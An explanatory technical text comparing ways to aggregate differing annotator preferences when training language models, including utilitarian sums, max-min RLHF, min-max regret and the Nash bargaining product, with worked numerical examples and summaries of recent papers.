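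Unanimous judgements work because σ(t)/σ(−t) = e^t, so the odds that everyone chose y, against everyone choosing y', are e raised to the sum of the types' reward gaps. A single Bradley-Terry annotator whose reward was the sum of the types' rewards would choose y over y' with the same odds. In the running example, one member of each type would agree about A and B 42% of the time, and 65% of those agreements would favour B. The log-odds are therefore 0.6, which equals B's lead over A in the equally weighted sum.

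This approach wastes data. If ten types are all indifferent between two answers, they agree on only one pair in 512. The paper proves that with more than three types, every consistent loss of this direct kind must discard all comparisons on which the types disagree. A developer who wants to use all the data can fit a reward model to each type, average the models, relabel the comparisons with the average and then run DPO. This takes extra training and storage, but a developer who already has the type rewards has done most of the extra work.

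The paper also tested the unanimous loss by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open language model, for three simulated types who liked long, short and mid-length text. The loss raised agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% under pooling to 93.9% for reward models, and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. The experiment redrew the simulated judgements of each pair until all three types agreed, so these figures don't include the effect of discarding pairs on which human annotators disagree.

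### A scale factor is a hidden weight

When types are weighted by size and the KL penalty is close to zero, the sum is 1.5 for A, 1.35 for B and 0.5 for C, so the rule picks A. Doubling type 2's rewards raises B's score to 1.65 and leaves A's at 1.5, so the rule picks B instead. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the same doubling shifts the probabilities gradually, lowering A's from 45% to 36% and raising B's from 39% to 42%.

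Doubling type 2's rewards has the same effect as changing the weights from 75% and 25% to 60% and 40%. On the original scale, A has the highest sum when type 1 has more than 67% of the weight, C when it has less than 36%, and B in between. Announcing weights of 75% and 25% therefore doesn't settle how much each type will count, because anything that increases the scale of type 2's fitted rewards also changes the effective weights. Normalized sums are meant to prevent this by setting every type's scale with the same convention.

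### When the data do not record types

Adding up the rewards requires a separate reward for each type, but many datasets don't record who made which comparison. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much average utility a developer can lose as a result. In their model, each person gives every answer a utility between 0 and 1, and everyone has the same sensitivity s. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A method with a distortion of 2 can lose half of the attainable average utility.

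Even with unlimited data, if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(s) = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s))

when there are many possible answers. At s = 2, people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 88% of the time, and D is 1.31. At s = 5 they do so 99.3% of the time, and D is 2.53.

To see where the loss comes from, let s = 5 and suppose 2.5% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 97.5% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The small group almost always chooses A, while the majority chooses nearly at random, with a slight lean against A. These preferences balance, so every answer wins half its comparisons and one cannot tell from the data which answer is A. Yet A's average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other answer.

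Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the best possible guarantee, D(s), under any limit on the KL divergence. It sets up a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and a random annotator picks the winner. The trained policy is an equilibrium of this game, so it wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that such a policy's average utility cannot fall too far below the highest. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium and is unrelated to the Nash product. In the running example, A beats B 54% of the time and C 69% of the time, so without a KL limit the equilibrium is "always A", which also has the highest size-weighted sum.

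Ordinary pooled training has weaker guarantees. Without a KL limit, its distortion is at most D(s)², and for large s it can be about twice D(s). With a limit, it can grow exponentially in s. This can happen when an answer appears in almost every comparison but the reference policy almost never gives it. Pooling then ranks the other answers mainly by how they fare against this one, even though the KL limit forces the trained policy to choose almost entirely among the others. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when the compared answers come from the reference policy.

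These guarantees depend on where zero utility is set. If everyone's utilities ran from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, the comparisons would look the same, but no policy could lose more than half of the attainable average. The bounds therefore assume that all annotators have the same minimum utility and the same sensitivity, neither of which can be determined from comparisons.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the optimal guarantee to every group at once, provided the model knows which group each person belongs to and may answer different groups differently. In a test on human ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with NLHF. Part of that gap arises because NLHF gives everyone the same policy.

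A developer can recover the utilitarian ranking from pooled comparisons under the further assumption that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) replaces the usual training loss, which discounts strong preferences, with one that only counts how often the model predicts the wrong winner. The fitted reward then follows the majority on each pair. Under symmetry, the majority prefers whichever answer has the higher average utility, so the method ranks the answers correctly. In simulations that used language models in place of real users and did not assume symmetry, the method cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%.

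Two types of unequal size are not symmetric. If type 2 cares twice as much as in the original example, the summed reward is higher for B, but a random annotator still chooses A over B 50.5% of the time, so the sign estimator would pick A.

### The type that gets nothing

"Always A" has the highest total and gives type 2 its worst answer every time. Critics say this shows that you can't always tell from a total how badly one group fares. The utilitarian replies that the sum already includes type 2's loss in full, and that choosing B would impose a larger loss on more people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present another of Harsanyi's arguments, in which an observer has an equal chance of being anyone affected. This observer has a 75% chance of belonging to type 1 and expects 1.5 from A and 1.35 from B.

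A cautious observer might still choose B to avoid the risk of getting nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that the aggregation theorem permits this, because it adds utilities, and utility need not rise in proportion to well-being. If the rewards in the example measure well-being and utility is its square root, the size-weighted sum is 1.16 for B and 1.06 for A. The observer's caution then gives priority to the worse-off, though the rule is still a sum. But a square root needs a meaningful zero, so this version loses the sum's main advantage over its rivals.

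Each type's value is also an average over many prompts, so a minority that loses on one prompt can win on another where it cares more. Such trades increase the sum. But a small group that disagrees with the majority about everything, and with equal strength, will lose every time.

Adding up rewards can also rank a divisive answer above a compromise. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* describes three equally large annotator types judging summaries. One values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0, another has the reverse preferences, and a third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each total 4 and the medium one totals 3, but pooled training ranks the medium one first. The paper treats this as a defect of pooling, because it promotes an answer that nobody likes much. A developer who worries more about people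 getting their worst answer could instead favor the pooled ranking.

One compromise maximizes the sum of people's utilities but limits how much anyone can lose. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes the options a model chooses between by their features. A model's impact is how much its choices change those features on average, compared with choosing at random. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of the features, their gain from the model is the same weighted sum of its impact. The possible impacts form a convex set, and the utilitarian optimum is the point farthest in the direction of people's average preferences. A developer who knows the preferences of each person or group can exclude the impacts that harm any of them by more than a chosen amount, then choose the remaining impact with the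 largest total gain.

In the running example, suppose the developer requires a value of at least 0.6 for type 2. The best policy then gives A and B half the time each, and the size-weighted total falls only from 1.5 to 1.425. This policy also maximizes a sum in which type 1 has two thirds of the weight, although every mix of A and B ties under those weights. Because the attainable values form a convex set, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum, so setting a minimum for type 2 works much like giving it extra weight. A developer who sets the same minimum for all types and raises it as far as any policy allows ends up with the max-min rule.

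## Protecting the worst-off type: the egalitarian view

The egalitarian rule, also called max-min, chooses the policy whose lowest type value is as high as possible. In the running example, "always B" gives type 1 a value of 1.4 and type 2 a value of 1.2, so type 2 is worse off. Moving some probability from B to C raises type 2's value and lowers type 1's, and the lowest value keeps rising until the two are equal. If p is the probability of B, that happens when

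1.4p = 1.2p + 2(1 − p),

so p = 10/11. The model gives B ten times out of eleven and C once, and each type gets 14/11, or about 1.27. With a KL penalty of β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the best policy spreads its answers more widely. It gives A 28% of the time, B 40% and C 32%, which is worth about 1.12 to each type.

### The case for the lowest value

Harsanyi's observer had a 75% chance of belonging to type 1 and therefore preferred A. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their place in it or the odds of each place. He argued that they would make the worst place as good as possible. An observer who reasoned this way would reject A, which could leave them with nothing, and choose the mix of B and C, which gives them 1.27 whichever type they belong to. Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions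 and goods such as income and opportunity, so a developer who applies his argument to a language model's answers has to assume that satisfied preferences matter in the same way.

Chakraborty and colleagues give a reason closer to RLHF practice. Learning a separate reward for each type doesn't by itself protect a minority, because the developer still has to train one model, and they want that model to serve diverse users without favouring any group. Max-min also doesn't depend on the size of each type, so recruiting too many annotators of one type doesn't change the result as long as the rewards are accurate.

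The max-min policy protects the worst-off type but lowers the size-weighted average from 1.5 under "always A" to 1.27. Three quarters of the annotators lose 0.73 each so that the remaining quarter can gain 1.27 each.

Max-min can also leave many ties. Suppose a third type values all three answers at 1. No policy can then raise the lowest value above 1, so every policy that gives the other two types at least 1 is optimal under max-min. "Half A, half C" ties with "always B", although B is better for types 1 and 2 and no worse for type 3. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest values, then the third-lowest, and so on. Here it again selects the mix of ten parts B and one part C. A leximin choice is always Pareto optimal, because any policy that dominated it would have the higher value at the first place where their sorted lists of values differ.

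### MaxMin-RLHF step by step

The method of Chakraborty and colleagues maximizes the lowest type value minus the usual KL penalty. It works as follows:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their comparisons, refit each model to its own annotators, and repeat until the assignments settle.
2. Compute each type's average reward under the current policy.
3. Take the type with the lowest average and update the policy to raise that type's reward, subject to the KL penalty. The update uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.
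4. Return to step 2.

In the running example, an equal mix of the three answers gives type 1 a value of 1.13 and type 2 a value of 1.07. The first update therefore uses type 2's reward and shifts probability away from A. Type 1 soon falls behind, and the next update uses its reward. With small steps and almost no KL penalty, the policy settles near the mix of B and C, with about 64% of the updates using type 2's reward. Type 2 needs more updates because switching from B to C raises its value by only 0.8, while lowering type 1's by 1.4.

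Step 2 compares reward levels across types, but neither the paper nor its appendix describes normalizing these rewards, so the algorithm uses whatever numbers the separate reward models produce. If one model gives much lower numbers to every answer, the algorithm will train on that type's reward alone. Zhong and colleagues set the zero point by assumption, adding the same constant to every party's reward. The max-min choice depends on the constant being the same for every party, but not on its size.

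A larger scale helps a type under the sum but can hurt it under max-min. If type 2's rewards double to 0, 2.4 and 4, "always B" gives type 1 a value of 1.4 and type 2 a value of 2.4, so type 1 now looks worse off, although only the scale has changed. Max-min then chooses A a third of the time and B two thirds, which lowers type 2's value on the original scale from 1.27 to 0.8. A type could therefore lose just because its annotators choose more consistently or because the developer trains its reward model for longer. The direction of the effect depends on where zero lies, since doubling negative rewards would make a type look worse off and bring it more help.

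Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, state a lemma that the worst-off type is the one whose own ideal policy spreads its probability most widely. This would identify the worst-off type without comparing reward levels. But adding a constant to one type's reward can change which type is worst off without changing any type's ideal policy, so the lemma cannot hold for rewards whose zero points are arbitrary.

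### Early experiments and a follow-up

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They used the film-review experiment described earlier, where the majority made up 80% of the simulated annotators. Unlike pooled training, MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is a fairly easy case, because a single review can satisfy both groups.

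A larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 played the annotators, with instructions to represent three pairs of opposed groups. In the first pair, one group wanted answers a schoolchild could understand and the other wanted answers only a specialist could understand. The second pair was split between concise and very informative answers, and the third between friendly and unfriendly ones. For comparison, the researchers trained models on a single pooled reward, with the first group outnumbering the second by up to ten to one. GPT-4 then judged each trained model's answers to 50 prompts against those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the win rates in per cent for the first and second groups, in that order, separated by a slash.

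| Training | Simple / specialist | Concise / informative | Friendly / unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 51.7 | 55.6 / 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8 / 48.0 | 52.1 / 49.4 | 58.1 / 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

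At a ratio of 10:1, the model trained on a single reward served the minority slightly worse than the original model did. Much of this is due to the pooled reward model. For the first pair of groups, it correctly predicted 70% of the second group's choices at 1:1 but only 42% at 10:1, which is worse than guessing.

The evidence for MaxMin-RLHF is weaker than the bottom row suggests. The paper reports one set of results for the method and describes the annotators behind its two reward models as evenly split. So only the 1:1 row compares the methods on similar data, and MaxMin-RLHF leads there by 1 to 8 points. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, though MaxMin-RLHF leads for all six groups.

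Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 test with different group sizes and found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20% before it served the two groups about equally well. In a variant where everyone liked short reviews but the minority cared mostly about positive sentiment, the minority's average score was 0.67 at a 20% share and 0.59 at 1%. A max-min policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81, so much of the shortfall came from reward models fitted to too little data.

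Their remedy is to learn a set of features from everybody's comparisons and then learn only how much each type cares about each feature. This raised the minority's score to 0.73 at a 20% share and 0.69 at 1%. They also tested both methods on school mathematics problems, where everyone valued correct answers but the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted detailed explanations. With a 5% minority, the shared features raised its score from 0.14 to 0.29. But the original method scored higher with larger minorities, by 0.32 to 0.28 at 15% and 0.30 to 0.27 at 20%. Sharing features may help when a type has few comparisons but obscure its distinctive preferences when it has more.

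These are still research results on small models and simulated groups. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, MaxMin-RLHF and similar methods make the aggregation rule more explicit, but some of this work is not yet settled practice.

### Averaging before or after taking the minimum

MaxMin-RLHF averages each type's reward over the policy's answers and then takes the minimum. A developer could instead take the minimum for each answer and then average. The lowest reward is 0 for A, 1.2 for B and 0 for C, so under this version the policy that always answers B scores highest. The two versions' scores differ most for a policy that answers A half the time and C half the time. Averaging first gives this policy a score of 1, because each type gets its favourite answer half the time. Taking the minimum first gives it 0, because both answers give one of the types a reward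 of 0.

Zhong and colleagues average each type's reward across prompts first, but their main analysis allows only policies that always give the same answer to the same prompt. With a single prompt, their egalitarian rule would also pick B. With eleven similar prompts, it could choose a policy that answers ten with B and one with C, and each type would again average 1.27.

Park and colleagues first combine the rewards for each answer, using the exponential formula given earlier. This formula, called log-sum-exp, approaches the minimum as α approaches minus infinity. At finite α, a small improvement for an annotator of type u raises the combined reward in proportion to exp(α·r_u). At α = −1, an annotator therefore counts about 2.7 times as much as one whose reward is higher by 1. In the running example, with annotators split 75 to 25, the rule picks A at α = 0 and switches to B once α falls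 below about −0.36. The share of annotators in each type still affects the combined reward at every finite α.

Park and colleagues associate the limit with leximin. The limiting function is the plain minimum, which doesn't break ties, but for any two lists of rewards, a sufficiently negative α gives the same ranking as leximin.

Outside language models, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* for averaging each objective's returns before applying the welfare function. They consider systems with several objectives, such as the interests of different user groups, and want each objective to do well over the whole course of the system's actions. Maximizing average welfare doesn't guarantee this when the welfare function is nonlinear.

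This argument is strongest when the same people use a model many times, because a good answer on one occasion can offset a bad one on another. It is weaker when each person asks only once. Under the mix of B and C, one type 1 user in eleven gets C, which is worth nothing to them, and another user's good answer doesn't make up for it. Taking the minimum first avoids this and produces an ordinary reward for each answer, which existing RLHF software can use. But it needs a common zero for every prompt, not just for each type's overall average.

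### When one type determines the outcome

Critics object that max-min can impose large losses on everyone else for a tiny gain to one type. Suppose a third type, of any size, values A and B at 0.5 and C at 0.6. Under the earlier mix of B and C, type 3 gets 0.51 and is worst off. The max-min solution then no longer includes B, and instead uses A 29% of the time and C 71%. Type 3's value rises by 0.06 to 0.57, while type 1's falls from 1.27 to 0.57.

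A committed egalitarian could accept this if type 3 really were so badly off. But the comparisons cannot establish that, because rewards of 1.5, 1.5 and 1.6 for type 3 would fit them equally well. Type 3 would then always get more than 1.27, and max-min would select the earlier mix again.

Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this dependence on the zero by using regret. A type's regret is the average reward it would get from its own ideal policy minus the average reward it gets from the policy under consideration. Their rule, min-max regret, makes the largest regret of any type as small as possible. A constant added to a type's reward cancels in the subtraction, even if it differs from prompt to prompt. In the example, type 3's regret can never exceed 0.1, so the rule chooses the earlier mix of B and C, which gives types 1 and 2 a regret of 0.73 each.

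The scale still matters. The table compares the two rules for types 1 and 2 alone, with almost no KL penalty. The figures in brackets are type 2's values on its original scale.

| Type 2's rewards | Max-min | Min-max regret |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91% B, 9% C (1.27) | 91% B, 9% C (1.27) |
| Plus 3 | A (0) | 91% B, 9% C (1.27) |
| Doubled | 33% A, 67% B (0.8) | 67% B, 33% C (1.47) |

Max-min and min-max regret agree on the original rewards because both types value their favourite answer at 2. Doubling type 2's rewards hurts type 2 under max-min but helps it under min-max regret, where its losses look larger. Regret also depends on the best reward each type could get, so adding an answer that only one type likes very much can change how min-max regret ranks the existing policies.

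Chidambaram and colleagues compute regret without separate reward models. They use the reward that each type's ideal policy implies, as in DPO, and the undetermined term cancels in the subtraction. Their practical algorithm starts with equal weights for all types and trains one policy with DPO for a few batches, weighting each annotator's comparisons by their type's current weight. It then measures every type's regret and sets each type's new weight in proportion to exp(η · regret), where η controls how sharply the weights respond. Training therefore shifts between types more gradually than in MaxMin-RLHF, which trains on one type at a time. Chidambaram and colleagues present the algorithm as a lightweight approximation, because an exact version would need to generate new answers continuously and keep every type's policy in memory. The DPO step also pools comparisons from different types,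 so it may not find the policy with the highest weighted sum of rewards even with the right weights.

Brodkey and colleagues make a related point about Group Robust Preference Optimization, a 2024 method that minimizes the largest training loss of any group. A group with a smaller loss can still be far from the lowest loss it could achieve. For instance, a group whose members choose almost at random will have a high loss under any policy, so the method may concentrate on that group and neglect others that it could help much more.

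Estimation errors can also give one type too much influence. If ten types all have a true value of 1 and the developer's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the lowest estimate will average about 0.54. Max-min will then train on a type that only appears badly off. This is especially likely to happen with small types, because their estimates are noisier.

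Zhong and colleagues handle uncertainty by judging each policy under the least favourable rewards consistent with the data. This prevents the developer from choosing a policy that looks good only because of optimistic estimates. Under max-min, however, this method lowers the estimated value most for types with the poorest data, which can make those types more influential. Mukherjee and colleagues subtract the same uncertainty penalty from every type, so their correction doesn't affect which type is estimated to be worst off.

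A developer can also limit the influence of the worst-off type by giving some weight to the others. The generalized Gini welfare function, which Siddique and colleagues use, sorts the values from lowest to highest and computes

w_1·v_(1) + w_2·v_(2) + … + w_k·v_(k), with w_1 > w_2 > … > w_k > 0.

Here v_(1) is the lowest value, so the weights apply to ranks rather than to particular types. The function behaves like a sum when the weights are nearly equal, and like max-min when almost all the weight is on the lowest value. It approximates leximin when each weight is far larger than the next.

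With only types 1 and 2, the function picks B if the lowest value gets between 50% and 64% of the weight, and the max-min mix if it gets more. With type 3 included and weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the earlier mix of B and C scores 0.89 and the mix of A and C scores 0.74, so a gain of 0.06 for type 3 no longer forces the switch. But the developer still has to know which type is worst off, so generalized Gini weights require the same common zero as max-min.

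## Maximizing the product of gains: the Nash view

The Nash rule measures how much each type gains over its disagreement point and maximizes the product of those gains. Write d_u for type u's disagreement point, so that its gain under policy π is V_u(π) − d_u. With k types and equal weights, the rule maximizes

(V_1(π) − d_1) × … × (V_k(π) − d_k).

Size weighting raises each gain to the power w_u. Unlike the sum and the minimum, the product doesn't need a common unit of reward, with or without these weights. But the developer has to decide what each type would get if the types agreed on nothing.

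### Nash's bargaining axioms

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash considered two people who can both gain from cooperating but disagree about how. They face a set of attainable pairs of utilities and a point d that they get if talks fail. The set must be convex, meaning that any mix of two attainable pairs is also attainable, and at least one pair must be better than d for both. Policies that choose answers at random satisfy the first condition automatically. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (2022), which applies the theory to models trained on several tasks at once, lists the four axioms that single out Nash's solution:

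- Pareto optimality: no attainable agreement is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else.
- Symmetry: swapping the players' names makes no difference.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the players didn't choose leaves their choice unchanged.
- Invariance: multiplying one player's utilities by a positive factor, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which agreement the players reach. The disagreement point changes along with the other utilities.

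Only the product of gains satisfies all four conditions, as the running example illustrates. Set both disagreement points to 0. "Always B" then has the highest product, 1.4 × 1.2 = 1.68. By invariance, we can divide type 1's rewards by 1.4 and type 2's by 1.2, which puts A at (1.43, 0), B at (1, 1) and C at (0, 1.67). No attainable pair now adds up to more than 2. Suppose every non-negative pair adding up to 2 or less were attainable. This larger set is symmetric, so (1, 1) is the only choice that satisfies both symmetry and Pareto optimality. Removing the pairs that aren't attainable cannot change the choice, so B is the solution. The argument works for any convex set, because we can always rescale the rewards so that the point with the highest product is at (1, 1) and no attainable pair adds up to more than 2.

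Weighting annotator types by size gives up symmetry. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) treats a person torn between moral theories as a group of bargainers, and uses the person's confidence in each theory as the exponent on that theory's gain. A type's share of the annotators can be used as its exponent in the same way.

Dropping independence of irrelevant alternatives instead allows the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which is also unaffected by shifting or rescaling any player's rewards. It gives every player the same fraction of the largest gain that player could get. In the running example, with zero as the disagreement point, this produces the same mix as max-min, ten parts B to one part C.

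### From one agreement to a ranking of policies

Nash's theorem picks a single agreement, but in 1979 Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura used the product as a social welfare function, which ranks every option. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, adapted their axioms to policies that serve several agents. Under the most important axiom, whether switching policies is an improvement depends only on the factor by which the switch multiplies each agent's value. Only the product, or a score that ranks policies in the same order, satisfies this axiom together with Pareto optimality, continuity and indifference to the agents' names. Doubling one agent's value therefore exactly offsets halving another's, whatever the two values were. Mandal and Gan assume rewards between 0 and 1 and measure values from 0, so their theorem takes the disagreement point as given.

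*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) describes the product as a contractualist alternative to the utilitarian sum, because maximizing it is a way to look for something the parties could agree on. The paper also compares how intuitive people find the two.

In the running example, with zero as the disagreement point and almost no KL penalty, equal weights select "always B". For size weights, let p be the probability of B in a mix with A. The rule maximizes

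0.75 · log(2 − 0.6p) + 0.25 · log(1.2p),

which peaks at p = 5/6. The model therefore gives A one time in six and B the rest of the time, for type values of 1.5 and 1.0. "Always B" is best as long as type 1 has between 40% and 70% of the weight. Above 70% the rule brings in A gradually, whereas the weighted sum jumps from B to A at 67%.

### Training on the product

Developers usually work with the logarithm of the product. As *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes, it has the same maximizers and is concave, so a search over mixed policies cannot get stuck on a merely local peak. Its gradient is

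Σ_u [w_u / (V_u(π) − d_u)] · ∇V_u(π).

Each training step therefore uses an ordinary weighted sum of the type rewards, with weights that the developer recomputes as the policy changes. Types with smaller gains get larger weights. If the policy gives A 99% of the time and B 1%, type 1's value is 1.994 and type 2's is 0.012. Under size weighting, a unit of type 2's reward then counts about 55 times as much as a unit of type 1's. If type 2's rewards and d_2 both double, ∇V_2 doubles and type 2's weight halves, so the step stays the same.

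At the size-weighted optimum, the weights are 0.75/1.5 = 0.5 for type 1 and 0.25/1.0 = 0.25 for type 2. The combined reward is then 1 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. Because A and B tie, the policy can settle on a mix of them.

With a KL penalty, the best policy gives answer y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp((λ_1·r_1(y) + … + λ_k·r_k(y))/β), where λ_u = w_u / (V_u(π*) − d_u).

This looks like the utilitarian policy, except that the weights depend on the values the policy produces, so the developer has to find them by repeated adjustment. With β = 1, equal weights and a uniform reference policy, the result is A 30% of the time, B 39% and C 31%.

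Small gains also make training sensitive to errors in the estimated gains. If a type's true gain is 0.1 and the estimate is off by 0.05, its weight will be either a third too low or double the correct value. Estimating gains from only a few prompts will therefore tend to overweight the types that are doing badly. A running average over many prompts is safer.

The order of operations matters here, as it did for max-min. Multiplying the rewards for each answer and then averaging gives "half A, half C" a score of 0, while multiplying the type values gives it 1. The average of the product is easy to compute for a single answer. For systems that make a long sequence of decisions, *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Tian and Peng, 2022) shows that even approximately maximizing it is computationally intractable. Maximizing the product of the averages is still a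 concave problem if the rewards and the environment are known.

### Proportional fairness and the guaranteed share

Let π* be the Nash policy and π' any other. Moving a small step from π* towards π' cannot raise the logarithm of the product, so the gradient gives

Σ_u w_u · (V_u(π') − V_u(π*)) / (V_u(π*) − d_u) ≤ 0.

This condition is called proportional fairness, and *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) uses "proportionally fair" as another name for the Nash solution. Under it, no switch can make the average percentage change in the types' gains positive. Going from the size-weighted optimum to "always B" raises type 2's gain by 20% and lowers type 1's by 6.7%. The weighted average is 0.25 × 20% − 0.75 × 6.7% = 0, which reflects the tie between A and B.

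Since the weights add up to 1, the same condition says that

Σ_u w_u · (V_u(π') − d_u) / (V_u(π*) − d_u) ≤ 1.

Now let π' be the best policy for one type, u. If no other type falls below its disagreement point under π', every term in the sum is zero or positive, so u's own term is at most 1. Therefore

V_u(π*) − d_u ≥ w_u · (V_u(π') − d_u).

Each type gets at least the fraction w_u of its best possible gain. In the example, size weighting guarantees type 1 a value of 1.5 and type 2 a value of 0.5. They get 1.5 and 1.0, respectively.

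The proof works for any π' that leaves no type below the disagreement point, including the max-min policy. With equal weights, every type therefore gets at least 1/k of what max-min would give it. Mandal and Gan prove this result and show that 1/k is the largest fraction that holds in general.

The guarantee assumes accurate rewards and policies that can mix answers. If type u's favourite policy pushes other types below their disagreement points, u's best possible gain must be taken only over policies that don't do so. A KL penalty also weakens the guarantee, lowering the fraction from w_u to, at worst, w_u / (1 + β·KL), where KL is the divergence of π' from the reference policy.

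### The pessimistic algorithm

Zhong and colleagues study how to find a Nash policy when the rewards have to come from limited data, with equal weights and one fixed answer to each prompt. In the 2026 revision of their paper, first circulated in 2024, the procedure is as follows:

1. Describe each answer by a long list of features, and model each party's reward as a weighted sum of them. Assume that all the parties' weight vectors are combinations of a few shared directions, and fit the directions and the combinations together from everyone's comparisons.
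2. Around each party's estimate, draw a confidence set containing the reward functions that its comparisons don't rule out.
3. Score each policy by its Nash welfare under the least favourable rewards in those sets.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The authors prove that, with high probability, the chosen policy's Nash welfare falls short of the best by at most a constant times

K · √((h² + F·h²·log F / k + log(k/δ)) / n).

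Here F is the number of features, h the number of shared directions, k the number of parties, n the number of comparisons per party and δ the allowed chance of failure. K measures how poorly the comparisons cover the kinds of answers the best policy would give. The shortfall halves when each party supplies four times as many comparisons. The same rate holds for the sum and the minimum.

Fitting each party separately would replace the first two terms in the bracket with roughly F. Sharing gives a better bound only when k is well above h²·log F. With 4,000 features and three shared directions, this requires more than about 75 parties, ignoring constants, so the bound is of little use to a developer with two or three annotator types.

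In a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, 24 features and three shared directions, the joint method came closer to the best Nash policy than separate fitting did at every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party. Two pooled baselines stayed far from that policy however much data they had. The experiment supports the statistical claims, but it had only 729 possible policies, far fewer than the answers a language model can give.

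### The constant C0

A product of rewards makes sense only if every reward is positive, so Zhong and colleagues add a constant C0 to every party's reward. C0 must exceed the magnitude of the most negative reward their model allows, but comparisons cannot determine its value. They acknowledge that different values may lead to different policies, and that their guarantees hold only for the value chosen.

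In the running example, raising C0 from 1 to 2 changes the winner. Suppose three equally weighted parties have type 1's rewards and one has type 2's. With C0 = 1, the product is 3³ × 1 = 27 for A and 2.4³ × 2.2 ≈ 30.4 for B, so B wins. With C0 = 2, it is 4³ × 2 = 128 for A and 3.4³ × 3.2 ≈ 125.8 for B, so A wins. A large C0 pushes the rule towards the utilitarian sum, because log(C0 + x) is close to log C0 + x/C0 when x is small next to C0. A developer who sets a high limit on the size of the rewards has to use a large C0, and so gets a rule close to the sum without having chosen it.

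The constant C0 also undermines the Nash product's protection against differences in scale. Zhong and colleagues recommend the product partly because multiplying one party's utilities by a factor leaves the choice unchanged. That is true if the factor also multiplies C0. But comparisons don't determine the scale of the original reward, and changing that scale doesn't change C0. With C0 = 2, doubling type 2's original rewards raises B's product to about 172.9 and leaves A's at 128, so the choice switches back to B.

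An appendix to the paper gives the bargaining version, which subtracts a separate zero point for each party. This removes both problems, but somebody still has to choose the zero points.

### Choosing the disagreement point

With the disagreement point fixed at zero, adding 3 to type 2's rewards moved the equal-weight choice from "always B" to 58% A and 42% B. This lowered type 2's value on the original scale from 1.2 to 0.5. The added 3 counts as a gain type 2 already has, so its further gains count for less. Setting type 2's disagreement value, d_2, to the value of an actual policy avoids this, because d_2 then also rises by 3.

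But annotator types never negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats bargaining as optimizing several objectives with a reference point, which here the developer has to choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt face the same difficulty with moral theories and compare several candidates for this point. The table applies three possible reference points to the running example, with two different reference policies. Each cell gives the chosen mix, followed by the values for types 1 and 2.

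| Disagreement point | Equal weights | Size weights |
|---|---|---|
| Each type's worst value (0 and 0) | B: 1.4, 1.2 | 17% A, 83% B: 1.5, 1.0 |
| Reference policy, one third each | 99% B, 1% C: 1.38, 1.21 | B: 1.4, 1.2 |
| Reference policy, 80% A, 10% B, 10% C | 65% A, 35% B: 1.79, 0.42 | 69% A, 31% B: 1.82, 0.37 |
| Random dictator | 98% B, 2% C: 1.38, 1.21 | 48% A, 52% B: 1.69, 0.63 |

If each type's gains are measured from the lowest value it could get, an answer that nobody wants can affect the result. Suppose we add an answer D that is worth 0 to type 1 and −4 to type 2. With equal weights, the product is now 2 × 4 = 8 for A and 1.4 × 5.2 = 7.28 for B, so the rule switches from "always B" to "always A". The share guarantee still holds, since type 2 keeps 4 of a possible gain of 6, but type 2 now gets the worst of the three original answers every time. A language model can always produce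 something worse, such as abuse or gibberish, so the lowest value has no natural limit. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see a reason to take the lowest value from among the Pareto-optimal options only, which would exclude D.

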